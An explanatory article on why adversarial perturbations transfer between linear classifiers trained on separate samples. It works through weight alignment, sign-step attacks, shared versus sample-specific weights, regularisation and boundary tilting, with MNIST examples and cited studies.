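# Why linear models trained on different data respond alike to the same adversarial input

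## What does it mean for an adversarial input to transfer between linear models?

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. Many adversarial examples also cause errors in models other than the one they were made for. Researchers call this transfer, and it occurs even between models trained on different data. Linear classifiers, which are among the simplest models, also show this effect, and in their case a little algebra and statistics explain much of it.

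### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds up the products and a constant. The result is the score, w·x + b, where w is the list of weights, called the weight vector, and b is the constant, called the bias. With two classes, the sign of the score determines the predicted class. The inputs whose score is zero form the decision boundary, which is a line when inputs have two components, a plane when they have three and a hyperplane when they have more. The weight vector is perpendicular to this boundary. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes no decision, so *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) fixes the length of w at 1. With more than two classes, each class has its own weight vector and bias,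 and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. Softmax regression works this way, and also converts the scores into probabilities without changing their order.

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, stores each image as 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s therefore has 784 weights, one per pixel, and one bias. The weights can be displayed as an image of the same size.

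Training searches for values of w and b that give a low average loss on a set of labelled examples. The loss is a number that grows as the score moves towards the wrong side. In logistic regression, the usual two-class method, an example with label y (+1 or −1) has the loss log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). This is close to zero for a confident right answer and grows roughly in proportion to the size of the score for a confident wrong one. Many methods add regularisation, a penalty on large weights, which makes the learned weights depend less on the particular sample. Some dependence remains, so a second batch of 3s and 7s would give a somewhat different w.

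### Adversarial perturbations and their size

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression model on MNIST 3s and 7s that misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images. When they shifted every pixel by 0.25, up or down depending only on the sign of that pixel's weight, the error rate rose to 99%. People can still read the altered digits, and the pattern of shifts does not look like a 3, a 7 or anything in between.

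The pattern of shifts is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input, chosen to make a model misclassify it. An adversarial direction is a related notion that ignores the size of the change. Charles and colleagues call a direction v adversarial for a classifier at a correctly classified input x if x + cv gets a different label for some positive step c. This is a weak condition for a two-class linear classifier, because half of all directions move the score towards zero, and any direction that does so, however slowly, crosses the boundary if followed far enough. The directions that matter in practice cross it within a small step, and identifying them requires a way to measure steps.

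A perturbation's size is commonly measured by its max norm, which is the largest change to any single component, or its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) gives the most damaging perturbation under each measure. Under a max-norm limit ε, every component moves by ε in whichever direction increases the loss, as in the digit example. Under a Euclidean limit, the perturbation points along the weight vector or directly against it, depending on the class, so components with large weights change most.

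The two limits allow different changes to an image. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives a Euclidean length of 0.25 × √784 = 7. Under a Euclidean limit of 7, an attacker could instead turn 49 pixels from fully black to fully white, which is enough to redraw part of a digit. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a written version of a keynote lecture, prefers the max norm for images for this reason. In its MNIST examples, a 4 and a 9 were only 2.83 apart in Euclidean distance, while random noise of at most 0.3 per pixel had a length of 4.8 and did not change a 4 into another digit. Transfer rates measured under the two limits are therefore hard to compare.

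### Surrogate, target and transfer

An adversarial perturbation transfers when it is computed only from one model, the surrogate, and succeeds against another, the target. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's weights and computes the perturbation from them. An attacker without those weights can train a surrogate, compute a perturbation from its weights, and try it on the target. Goodfellow illustrates transfer with two logistic regression models trained on different subsets of MNIST 3s and 7s. Their weights look much alike when displayed as images, so a perturbation computed from one model is close to the one computed from the other.

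Linearity alone does not guarantee that an adversarial input will transfer between classifiers. Charles and colleagues draw two straight boundaries that both separate the same points correctly, and show that a step perpendicular to one boundary need not move any point across the other. Whether an attack transfers depends on the weights that training produces.

How the surrogate gets its labels also matters. In some attacks, the attacker sends inputs to the target and trains the surrogate on the answers. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, attacked commercial classifiers run by Amazon and Google this way. Such a surrogate is trained to imitate the target, so we learn little from its success about why two independently trained models should agree. Demontis and colleagues ran a cleaner test on 8s and 9s, training the target on 5,900 images and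 the surrogate on 5,900 others, with no labels taken from the target.

Transfer also depends on how far past the surrogate's boundary the input is pushed. The shortest Euclidean perturbation that reaches the boundary is perpendicular to it and has length |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Gubri (2018), in *Adversarial Perturbation Intensity Achieving Chosen Intra-Technique Transferability Level for Logistic Regression*, points out that an input that only just crosses the surrogate's boundary can stay on the correct side of the target's, even when the two models differ very little. To reduce this risk, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a paper first published in 2013, sought inputs that the surrogate misclassifies with high confidence. The software library *AdversariaLib* (2016) includes a demonstration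 on a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to leave a wide gap between its boundary and the data. The demonstration changes an image of a 3 step by step until the classifier first labels it a 7, then keeps changing it so that it lies farther past the boundary. A low transfer rate may therefore reflect a perturbation that was too small rather than a difference between the models.

Papernot and colleagues report the share of adversarial examples made for one model that a second model also misclassifies. The second model would have misclassified some of those inputs without any perturbation, so this figure should be compared with its ordinary error rate. Their formal definition avoids this problem by counting only inputs whose label from the second model changes when the perturbation is added.

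### Three meanings of "different datasets"

"Different data" most often means separate samples from one distribution. The two training sets have no examples in common, but the same process generated both. Papernot and colleagues, for example, split MNIST into five disjoint sets of 10,000 images. Biggio and colleagues also assume such samples in their attack scenario, as do Gubri in an analysis of logistic regression and Charles and colleagues in their theorem on independent training sets. Most of the evidence on linear models concerns this case, which is also the most favourable for agreement because two parts of a single collection are about as similar as separate samples can be.

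"Different datasets" can also mean data for the same task from different distributions, such as digits scanned from envelopes and digits drawn on a touchscreen. Two models trained on such datasets may learn different weights even with unlimited data. The available experiments use deep networks. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack* (2020) paired surrogates and targets whose training data and label sets overlapped only in part, and found that attacks still transferred often, but less well than between models with the same training data. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) trained a network to generate perturbations using only paintings, cartoons or medical images. Those perturbations fooled classifiers of ordinary photographs, with success rates of up to about 99%. This experiment varied the data used to create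 the perturbations, so it is a less direct test than comparing two classifiers trained on different data.

Finally, the datasets may describe the same objects by different input features. One spam filter might count words while another records senders and links. Their weight vectors then have different components, so the angle between them is undefined. An attacker can change each filter's features only by changing the e-mail itself. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) models this by writing each classifier as w·φ(x) + b, where φ is a rule that turns the raw input into features. Whether a perturbation transfers then depends on how well φ preserves the direction from one class average to the other. The paper also constructs a task on which adversarial examples fail to transfer between a linear and a quadratic model. Most attack studies set the issue aside by assuming that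 the attacker knows which features the target uses, as Biggio and colleagues, Demontis and colleagues, and Gubri do.

### Three meanings of "similar response"

Two models respond alike in the weakest sense if both misclassify the altered input. This is what a transfer rate usually measures.

A stricter standard requires both models to give the same wrong class. With only two classes, 3 and 7, this adds nothing, since a misclassified 3 can only be labelled a 7. With ten digits, the models could make different errors, so their agreement needs explaining. Agreement on the wrong class is different from the success of a targeted attack, in which the attacker picks that class in advance. Goodfellow gives the example of an intruder at a secure building, who needs a face recognition system to mistake them for a particular person with access, not just anyone. According to *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks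 on ImageNet* (2021), if the surrogate gives the class the attacker wanted and the target model gives some third class, the attack has transferred only in the untargeted sense. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, targeted transfer succeeds far less often than untargeted transfer, and *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes the same gap more generally. These findings are compatible with frequent agreement on the wrong class, because two models can give the same wrong answer without it being the one the attacker chose.

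In the last sense, an adversarial input transfers when the same perturbation shifts both models' scores by a similar amount. Demontis and colleagues use a definition close to this one. They define an attack's transferability as the target's loss on the altered input, which varies smoothly instead of jumping at the decision boundary. Two models' scores can shift by similar amounts without both models making an error. Suppose a perturbation lowers one model's score from 2 to −3 and another's from 6 to 1. Both scores fall by 5, but only the first model makes a mistake. The size of a shift also depends on the scale of the weights, because doubling w and b doubles every shift without changing any decision. To compare shifts fairly, we first divide each one by the length of that model's weight vector. For a perturbation of fixed Euclidean length, the remaining factor is the models' alignment, which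 is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors.

### How agreement became a puzzle

Attacks on linear classifiers are older than the term "adversarial example". *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, fooled linear spam filters by editing the e-mails. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues used surrogate models trained on separate data. Later that year Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term and showed that changes too small to see could make a deep network misclassify an image. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, they also reported that the same altered image often fooled networks with other architectures and networks trained on other subsets of the data. Shallow softmax models were also vulnerable, so depth could not be the whole cause.

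Transfer is hard to reconcile with the common explanations at the time, which were that deep networks are extremely nonlinear and that they overfit, meaning that they fit accidents of their training sample along with the real pattern. A second sample has different accidents, so a model trained on it should make its odd mistakes on different inputs. In one version of the older view, which Goodfellow and colleagues compare to the rational numbers among the reals, adversarial examples are everywhere, but each occupies a very precise spot. There would then be no particular reason for one model's adversarial example to fool another model, and even less reason for both models to give it the same wrong label.

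The 3-versus-7 classifier is further evidence against overfitting as an explanation. It has only 785 parameters and does well on ordinary images, yet it fails on almost every perturbed one. When Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve deep networks, perturbations aimed at a single member still gave the ensemble an error rate of 87.9%. Those networks had different random seeds but were trained on the same data, so the result is stronger evidence against quirks of the training run as the cause than against quirks of the sample.

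"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) attributes transfer to linearity. It argues that a perturbation works along a broad direction rather than at an isolated point, and that linear classifiers trained on different subsets learn roughly the same weights because learning algorithms generalise. The paper assumes the second claim. Its experiment on agreement compared a deep network with a softmax model and with a radial basis function network, which responds only near particular points, but did not compare linear models trained on separate samples. A 2020 summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports as an observation that linear models trained on different datasets respond alike, even predicting the same wrong class, although the original experiment did not measure this.

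## Why does an input crafted against one linear model move another?

When an attacker adds a perturbation r to an input x, a linear classifier's score, w·x + b, changes by w·r, whatever x is. The same perturbation changes the scores of two classifiers with weights w₁ and w₂ by w₁·r and w₂·r. Transfer from the first model to the second therefore depends on how these two changes compare when the attacker has chosen r to do the most damage to the first.

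### The worst perturbation for one model

Suppose a correctly classified input has a positive score, so the attacker needs to lower the score. (For the other class, every sign reverses.) If each component can change by at most ε, the worst perturbation can be written −ε sign(w), where sign(w) replaces each weight with +1 or −1. Each component then contributes −ε|wᵢ| to the dot product, the lowest possible value, so the score falls by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

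Under a Euclidean limit, the worst perturbation points directly against w and lowers the score by ε‖w‖, because w·r = ‖w‖‖r‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and r, and cos θ is at least −1. Demontis and colleagues also use a third limit, on the sum of the absolute changes, for Android malware, where each component records whether an app has a certain feature. Under this limit, the attacker changes only the few components with the largest weights. Under any of these limits, a successful perturbation exists exactly when the largest possible drop is at least as big as the input's score. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) prove this in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* for classifiers without a bias.

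Goodfellow and colleagues extended the sign step to nonlinear models. Their fast gradient sign method computes the input gradient, which is how fast the loss rises as each component of the input increases. It then perturbs the input by ε times the sign of this gradient. In logistic regression the gradient is a multiple of the weight vector, so the method gives exactly the worst perturbation. For a neural network the result is approximate, because the gradient changes as the input moves.

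A step of ε = 0.25 causes the model to misclassify every image whose score was on the correct side by less than 0.25‖w‖₁. This step raised the error on 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%, so only about 1% of the test images had a larger score than that. With the same ε, a softmax classifier for all ten digits misclassified 99.9% of images, with an average confidence of 79.3%.

### Why small changes add up

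If the input has n components and the weights have an average size of m, the sign step lowers the score by εmn. The limit ε stays the same as n grows, so changes that are each too small to matter can add up to a large change in the score. With 784 weights of size 1 and ε = 0.25, the score falls by 196.

Random noise of the same size changes the score far less. If each of the 784 pixels moves up or down by 0.25 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.25 × √784 = 7. The sign step changes it √784 = 28 times as much.

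The size of this gap can depend on the weights. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) compares the smallest perturbation that changes a linear classifier's answer with the amount of random noise that changes it with some small, fixed probability. Under a Euclidean limit, the noise must be larger by a factor of order √n, whatever the weights. Under a per-component limit, the factor is of order ‖w‖₁/‖w‖. This is √n when all weights have the same size and about 0.8√n when the weight vector points in a random direction. It falls to 1 when the classifier uses a single component, because there are then no contributions from different components to cancel each other.

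The constants matter too. In a worked example with 2,500 components, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* found that random noise had to be at least 15 times as large as the adversarial perturbation.

The factor is smaller than √2,500 = 50 partly because that 2015 analysis required the noise to change the label in only 1% of draws. Training with random noise also prepares a model poorly for an attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a deep network on digits with random noise of ±ε on every pixel, it misclassified 86.2% of fast gradient sign examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Training on adversarial examples cut the error rate to 17.9%.

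Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that dimension cannot explain the weakness of linear models, because the ordinary score w·x also grows with the number of components. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine on each version. Causing 99% of the digits to be misclassified took a perturbation of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. They also built a task from 100 × 100 images whose left half is noise and whose right half is all black or all white. The trained classifier ignores the left half, so an attacker can reach its boundary only by turning the right half grey, which anyone would notice.

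As the objection says, high dimension alone does not make a linear classifier fragile. Fragility depends on the size of ε‖w‖₁ or ε‖w‖ relative to the scores of ordinary inputs. Those scores stay small when the contributions of different pixels mostly cancel, but in the black-and-white task the contributions all have the same sign. The comparison with random noise still holds, however. With weights of similar size, enlarging the digits raises the ratio of the worst perturbation's effect to that of random noise from about 28 to about 200.

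### Adding a second model

Suppose an attacker computes the worst Euclidean perturbation of norm ε for a surrogate with weight vector w₁ and applies it to a target with weight vector w₂. The perturbation is −εw₁/‖w₁‖, so the target's score falls by ε(w₁·w₂)/‖w₁‖. This equals ε‖w₂‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two weight vectors and cos θ is the models' alignment. A white-box attack on the target would have lowered the score by ε‖w₂‖, so the transferred perturbation achieves a fraction cos θ of the white-box reduction.

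A transferred perturbation must be 1/cos θ times as long as the white-box one to reach the target's boundary, where cos θ is the alignment between the two models' weight vectors. That is 11% longer at an alignment of 0.9 and twice as long at 0.5. At zero alignment the perturbation does not change the target's score, and at negative alignment it pushes the score further towards the right answer.

Two unrelated directions in 784 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±1/√784, or ±0.036. A perturbation crafted against a surrogate with unrelated weights would therefore move the target model no more than random noise would, while a cosine of 0.5 between the two models' weights would make it about 14 times as effective. Perturbations can transfer much better than chance between models trained on separate samples because the models learn similar weights, for reasons the next section explains.

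Demontis and colleagues derive the same result for any model whose loss is roughly linear near the input. Under a Euclidean limit, the attacker takes a step of length ε along the surrogate's input gradient. The target's loss then rises by approximately

ε × (length of the target's gradient) × (cosine of the angle between the two gradients).

For a linear classifier, with the loss they use (the score multiplied by −y), the gradient is −yw and the formula is exact. The cosine is again the alignment. The other factor, the length of the target's gradient, doesn't depend on the surrogate and limits how much damage any attack can do. In their test on 8s and 9s, a weakly regularised linear support vector machine had an error rate of 96% under a white-box perturbation of length 1, while a strongly regularised one, which had smaller gradients, had an error rate of only 19%.

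Gradient length is a fair measure of vulnerability only between similar models, because it depends on the scale of the weights, as does the size of a score shift. Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing gradient lengths across learning algorithms. Their weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable.

Transfer can be stronger in one direction than the other, because alignment is the same both ways but gradient length is not. The two support vector machines had an alignment of about a third. Perturbations of length 1 from the strongly regularised one gave the weakly regularised one an error rate of 28%, compared with 5% in the other direction. Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, give the same explanation for unequal transfer between neural networks.

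The formula predicts changes in loss, but error rates need not change in proportion, because an error occurs only if the score crosses zero. Even so, across the pairs of linear and nonlinear models that Demontis and colleagues tested, alignment correlated at 0.91 with the ratio of the transferred error rate to the white-box error rate.

### What low and high alignment allow

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes using differences between models as a defence. An organisation keeps many models of nearly equal accuracy and, once it detects an attack, switches to one that the attack does not fool. Such a model is more likely to exist when the models are more varied.

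Perpendicular gradients give less protection against an attacker who knows several of the models. Adam and colleagues point out that even if two gradients are perpendicular, a step along their sum harms both models. For two perpendicular weight vectors of equal length, that step has a cosine of 0.71 with each. If an input is equally far from both boundaries, the attacker can cross both with a perturbation only 1.41 times as long as either model alone would require.

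Some perturbations fail to transfer even between highly aligned models. Vilucchio and colleagues study perturbations perpendicular to one model's weight vector, which leave that model's score unchanged but can still move the input across another model's boundary. If the alignment is 0.9, the part of w₂ perpendicular to w₁ has 0.44 times the length of w₂. An attacker can therefore fool the second model without changing the first model's score by using a perturbation about 2.3 times as long as the shortest one that fools the second model. Perturbations transfer well between aligned models when the attacker aims them along a weight vector, as standard attacks do.

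The cosine between two models' gradients predicts transfer less reliably for deep networks, whose gradients change as the attack alters the input. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that the gradients of different image networks were almost perpendicular for most images, even though adversarial images often transferred between them.

### Counting signs

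Under a per-component limit of ε, the attacker uses only the signs of the surrogate's weights. The step −ε sign(w₁) lowers the target's score in components where the two models' weights have the same sign and raises it where the signs differ. The total drop is ε(M − D), where M is the sum of the absolute values of the target's weights whose signs match the surrogate's, and D is the same sum for those whose signs differ. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, write the effect of a sign step in this form.

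If all the target's weights have the same size and a fraction p of the signs match, the step does p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 times the white-box damage. Matching 90% of the signs gives 80% of the damage, matching 75% gives half, and matching 50%, as guessing would on average, gives none.

When the weights differ in size, sign mismatches on small weights only slightly reduce the input's effect. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tested this on three neural networks by setting the signs correctly for the 30% of components with the largest gradients and at random for the rest. The networks then misclassified about 70% of the images they had classified correctly before.

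### An example with four components

Take two classifiers without a bias, with weight vectors w₁ = (2, −1, 1, −2) and w₂ = (1, −1, 2, −2). Both vectors have length √10 and their dot product is 2 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 9, so their alignment is 9/10 = 0.9. Both classifiers give the input x = (1, 0.1, 1, 0) a score of 2.9. The attacker sees only w₁.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the attack | 2.9 | 2.9 |
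| Change from a Euclidean step of length 1 | −3.16 | −2.85 |
| Score after the Euclidean step | −0.26 | 0.05 |
| Change from a sign step of 0.5 per component | −3 | −3 |
| Score after the sign step | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The Euclidean step fools the surrogate but narrowly fails on the target. The sign step fools both, because the two weight vectors have the same sign in every coordinate. Both steps have a Euclidean length of 1, but the sign step lowers the surrogate's score slightly less than the Euclidean step does and the target's score somewhat more. Random changes of ±0.5 would rarely work, because only the sign step, out of 16 possible patterns, lowers either score by 3, and no other pattern lowers either by more than 2.

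If the second weight of model 2 were +1 instead of −1, one sign in four would differ and the alignment would drop to 0.7. The sign step would lower that model's score by 2, two-thirds of the white-box damage. This is more than the half that the rule for equal weights would predict, because the mismatch falls on one of the smaller weights.

### How many directions work

An attacker can use any direction that reaches the boundary within the size limit, not just the most direct one. For a linear model, a direction whose cosine with the most direct one is α reaches the boundary after 1/α times the shortest distance. If the size limit is five times the shortest distance, any direction with a cosine of at least 0.2 works.

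*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* proves that the maximum number of such directions that can be perpendicular to one another is 1/α², rounded down, or the number of input dimensions if that is smaller. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared cosines between a gradient and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so no more than 1/α² of them can have a cosine of at least α. Rotating the coordinate axes until the gradient makes equal angles with the maximum number of them gives a set of that size. If the input has enough dimensions, the maximum is 25 for α = 0.2 and 100 for α = 0.1.

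These directions also transfer to a second linear model. In the equal-angle construction, they add up to a vector along w₁. If w₁ and w₂ have the same length, a step along each direction therefore moves the second model's score, on average, cos θ times as much as the first model's. Some directions move the second score more than this average and others less, and a few may move it the wrong way.

The paper used this construction to attack two fully connected neural networks trained on MNIST, with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 5. It found an average of 44 perpendicular directions per image that fooled the first network, and about 25 of them also fooled the second. Random steps of length 5 within the space spanned by these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. Two convolutional networks shared far fewer directions, about 2 out of 15 on average, but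 random steps within the corresponding space still fooled the first network 80% of the time and the second 63%.

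## Why do models trained on different samples learn similar weights?

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the similarity between separately trained models to generalisation. They hypothesise that an algorithm that generalises learns nearly the same weights from any subset of the data, and that models with similar weights therefore share adversarial examples.

However, generalisation does not guarantee stable weights, because two quite different weight vectors can both give right answers on new inputs.

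### Shared and private parts

The weight vector that a model learns from a sample is the sum of a shared part and a private part, w = s + p. The shared part, s, is the average of the weight vectors that the same algorithm would learn from all possible samples of that size. The private part, p, is what this particular sample adds to that average.

Two models trained in the same way on separate samples have the same s and independent private parts, p₁ and p₂. Independent random vectors with many components are usually almost perpendicular, so p₁ and p₂ contribute little to the dot product of the two weight vectors, which is close to ‖s‖². They do make each weight vector longer. The alignment is therefore approximately

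‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + ‖p‖²),

where ‖p‖ is the typical length of a private part. If the private part is half as long as the shared part, the alignment is 0.8. If they are equally long it is 0.5, and if the private part is twice as long it is 0.2.

A perturbation along the surrogate's weight vector also has a shared and a private component. The shared component lowers both models' scores, while the private component lowers the surrogate's score and hardly changes the target's. This holds only if the models' private components are spread over many directions. If they lay in only a few, two of them could point the same way or opposite ways by chance.

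### The simplest case

Suppose each input is x = yμ + noise, where y is the label (+1 or −1), μ is a fixed vector and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in each of d components. The classifier has no bias, and its weight vector is the average of y·x over n training examples. Multiplying an example by its label gives μ plus noise, so the average is μ plus averaged noise. The shared part is then μ. The private part is the averaged noise, which has variance σ²/n per component and a typical squared length of σ²d/n. Two independently trained models therefore have an alignment of about

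‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + σ²d/n).

The classifier is right whenever y(w·x) is positive. This product has mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖, so the accuracy is Φ((‖μ‖/σ) cos φ), where φ is the angle between w and μ, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. In this setting, cos φ is the square root of the alignment between two models.

The table below uses d = 784, the dimension of MNIST images, with σ = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 3. The last two columns show how far an input equal to its class mean must move along the surrogate's weight vector to change each model's answer.

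| Training examples | Alignment | Accuracy | Step that fools the surrogate | Step that fools the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.19 | 90% | 1.30 | 6.94 |
| 80 | 0.48 | 98.1% | 2.08 | 4.34 |
| 784 | 0.90 | 99.8% | 2.85 | 3.16 |
| 7,840 | 0.99 | 99.9% | 2.98 | 3.02 |

Fooling the target takes a step 1.1 times as long as fooling the surrogate with 784 training examples, and 2.1 times as long with 80. A smaller sample makes the surrogate easier to fool and the target harder to fool with the same perturbation. Both effects come from the private part of the surrogate's weights, which is longer when the sample is smaller. Moving the input along this part changes the surrogate's output, but uses up length that would otherwise have changed the target's output.

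### Why high accuracy does not guarantee alignment

As the number of examples drops from 784 to 80, accuracy falls by less than two percentage points while alignment falls by almost half. Accuracy depends on the angle between a weight vector and μ, not on which side of μ the vector lies. *How abundant are good interpolators?* (2026) uses the same property to analyze linear classifiers on Gaussian inputs, where the error depends only on the overlap with the true signal direction. All weight vectors at a given angle to that direction are equally accurate, even if they are far apart.

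On easy tasks, accuracy is even less informative. If ‖μ‖ were 10 instead of 3, a weight vector with a cosine of only 0.3 to μ would still be right 99.9% of the time. Two such models whose components orthogonal to μ were unrelated would have an alignment of 0.09, and a perturbation would need to be about 11 times as long to fool the target as to fool the surrogate.

Hsu and colleagues prove that a near-optimal model stays near-optimal when a small part of the data changes. If two datasets of n examples differ in K of them, any model whose error is within ε of the best on one dataset is within ε + 2K/n of the best on the other. In their tests on decision trees, changing 6% of the data left more than 80% of the near-optimal models in the set once they had widened the tolerance in this way. But the theorem covers the whole set of near-optimal models and doesn't determine which one training will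 select. The guarantee is also empty for two entirely separate samples, because K then equals n and the extra tolerance is 2, which is more than any error rate.

More data shrinks the part of a model's weights that is specific to its sample, but may not eliminate it. Vilucchio and colleagues study labels generated by a true linear rule, with many input dimensions and many examples. At any finite ratio of examples to dimensions, even the best possible estimator stays somewhat misaligned with the true weights, and its error falls roughly in inverse proportion to that ratio. But if the true weights are mostly zero or can take only certain discrete values, they can be recovered exactly from a large enough sample, leaving no sample-specific part.

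Models trained on overlapping samples look more alike than models trained on separate ones. *Asymptotics of resampling without replacement in robust and logistic regression* (Bellec and Koriyama, 2024) calculates this effect for random subsets that each contain a fraction q of one dataset, so that two subsets share about a fraction q of their examples. In robust regression, a form of linear regression that limits the influence of outliers, the correlation between the two models' errors converges to a value between 0 and q. With subsets of half the data, that value is at most 0.5. For logistic regression, the paper also finds an exact limit, given by the solution of a single equation.

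Most of these results assume Gaussian inputs with equal variance in every direction, and they may not hold for other data. Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, trained linear classifiers on the same kind of data as in the simplest case above, but let an adversary shift every training input. In 100 dimensions the classifiers reached perfect test accuracy even when the shifts were four times as large as the class mean in each component, which made most inputs look mislabelled. But a deep network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, did no better than guessing when the shifts were about half the pixel range. Hayes studied adversarial training, not transfer, but the alignment formula can also fail on real images, because they vary far more in some directions than in others, and this changes where the private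 part lies.

### Directions in which the data vary little

Neighbouring pixels in a digit image usually have similar values, so their sum varies a lot from image to image and their difference varies little. A learning algorithm can estimate the weight along a direction only from inputs that differ in that direction. If the inputs hardly differ there, a few noisy labels can change the estimate a lot.

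Least squares, which chooses the weights that minimise the squared gap between score and label, shows this clearly. Suppose each label is a linear function of the input plus noise of variance v, and there are many more examples than dimensions. Along a principal direction of the data (one of the perpendicular axes along which the inputs vary independently) with variance λ, the private part has variance of about

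v / (nλ).

A direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore has a hundred times the sampling error.

Ridge regression adds a penalty of α‖w‖² to the average squared error. The effect is to multiply the least-squares weight along each principal direction by λ/(λ + α), which is close to 1 where the variance is much larger than α and close to 0 where it is much smaller. The variance of the private part becomes

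(v/n) × λ / (λ + α)².

The penalty shrinks the shared and private parts along a given direction by the same factor. It raises the overall alignment because it shrinks the weights most along directions where the private part is relatively large.

Suppose a model has many directions, half with variance 1 and half with variance 0.01, the true weights are equally large in all of them, and v/n is 1% of the square of a true weight. The squared size of the private part is then 1% of that of the shared part in the high-variance directions, but the two are equal in the low-variance directions. Two models fitted by least squares have an alignment of 0.66, and a ridge penalty of α = 0.1 raises it to 0.98. The penalty also shrinks the weights along the low-variance directions to 9% of their true size, so the models lose most of the real signal there.

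When α is very large, the ridge weights become proportional to the average of y·x, which gives the classifier used in the Gaussian calculation. The private part of that classifier is largest in the directions where the data vary most, the reverse of least squares. Between these extremes, λ/(λ + α)² peaks at λ = α, so a stronger penalty moves the peak towards directions of higher variance, though it reduces the sampling error in every direction.

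*A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2026) obtains the same expression for linear denoisers, which are linear models that remove noise from images. The formula replaces the penalty with a larger number, κ, because having few examples per dimension acts like additional regularisation. In large samples, the variance between models trained on separate data falls as 1/n. When the denoisers generate whole images, it takes many more examples for their outputs to begin to match in the low-variance directions, which hold the fine detail.

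They also compared models fitted to two non-overlapping sets of 30,000 face photographs. Linear models that used only the mean and covariance of each set's pixels turned the same starting noise into almost identical images, so these statistics are nearly the same in both sets. Deep networks also produced similar images from the two sets, but the networks disagreed much more than the linear theory predicts. A linear classifier needs the relation between pixels and labels as well as the mean and covariance, and estimating that relation adds sampling error.

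Hsu and colleagues cite a more general result on regularisation, a 2002 theorem by Bousquet and Elisseeff. The theorem covers a family of methods that includes regularised linear classifiers. It limits how much a model can change when one training example changes, and the limit is tighter when regularisation is stronger. This supports the stability hypothesis, though replacing a single example is a much smaller change than drawing a new sample.

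### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin explain adversarial examples mainly through low-variance directions. Real data occupy a thin region of the input space. A boundary can separate the classes within that region and still tilt so far that it lies very close to the data. A small step out of the region can then cross the boundary.

They measure the lean against the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class with the closer mean. Its weight vector points from one class mean to the other. They call the angle between this vector and a trained model's weight vector the deviation angle. When the boundary passes near the midpoint between the class means, a larger deviation angle means that a shorter perturbation can change the predicted class.

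Tilting the boundary can leave accuracy almost unchanged. In one of their examples, the data have variance 1 along the original weight direction and one millionth along another direction, z. Rotating the weight vector from 9° to 81° towards z changes the predicted label of only 0.2% of inputs. But the shortest perturbation from a class mean to the boundary shrinks to about a sixth of its former length.

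The same geometry shows that transfer can fail badly between accurate models. Suppose one model tilts by 81° towards z and another by 81° the opposite way. They disagree on only about 0.4% of ordinary inputs, but the angle between their weight vectors is 162°, an alignment of −0.95. A perturbation that fools one model moves the input further onto the correct side of the other's decision boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues summarise their explanation of transfer by noting that models trained for the same task learn similar functions, but these two models compute almost the same function on the data and nearly opposite functions along z.

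To see whether training produces such tilts, Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines on MNIST 3s and 7s at seven levels of regularisation. The deviation angle rose from about 4° with the strongest regularisation to about 83° with the weakest, and the test error was lowest at intermediate levels. They split the weights by how much the data varied in each direction. At moderate levels, the weight vector departed from the nearest centroid classifier mainly along high-variance directions. At the three weakest levels, it tilted increasingly along low-variance directions and looked like random noise when displayed as an image. The training error approached zero at those levels while the test error rose, the usual sign of overfitting.

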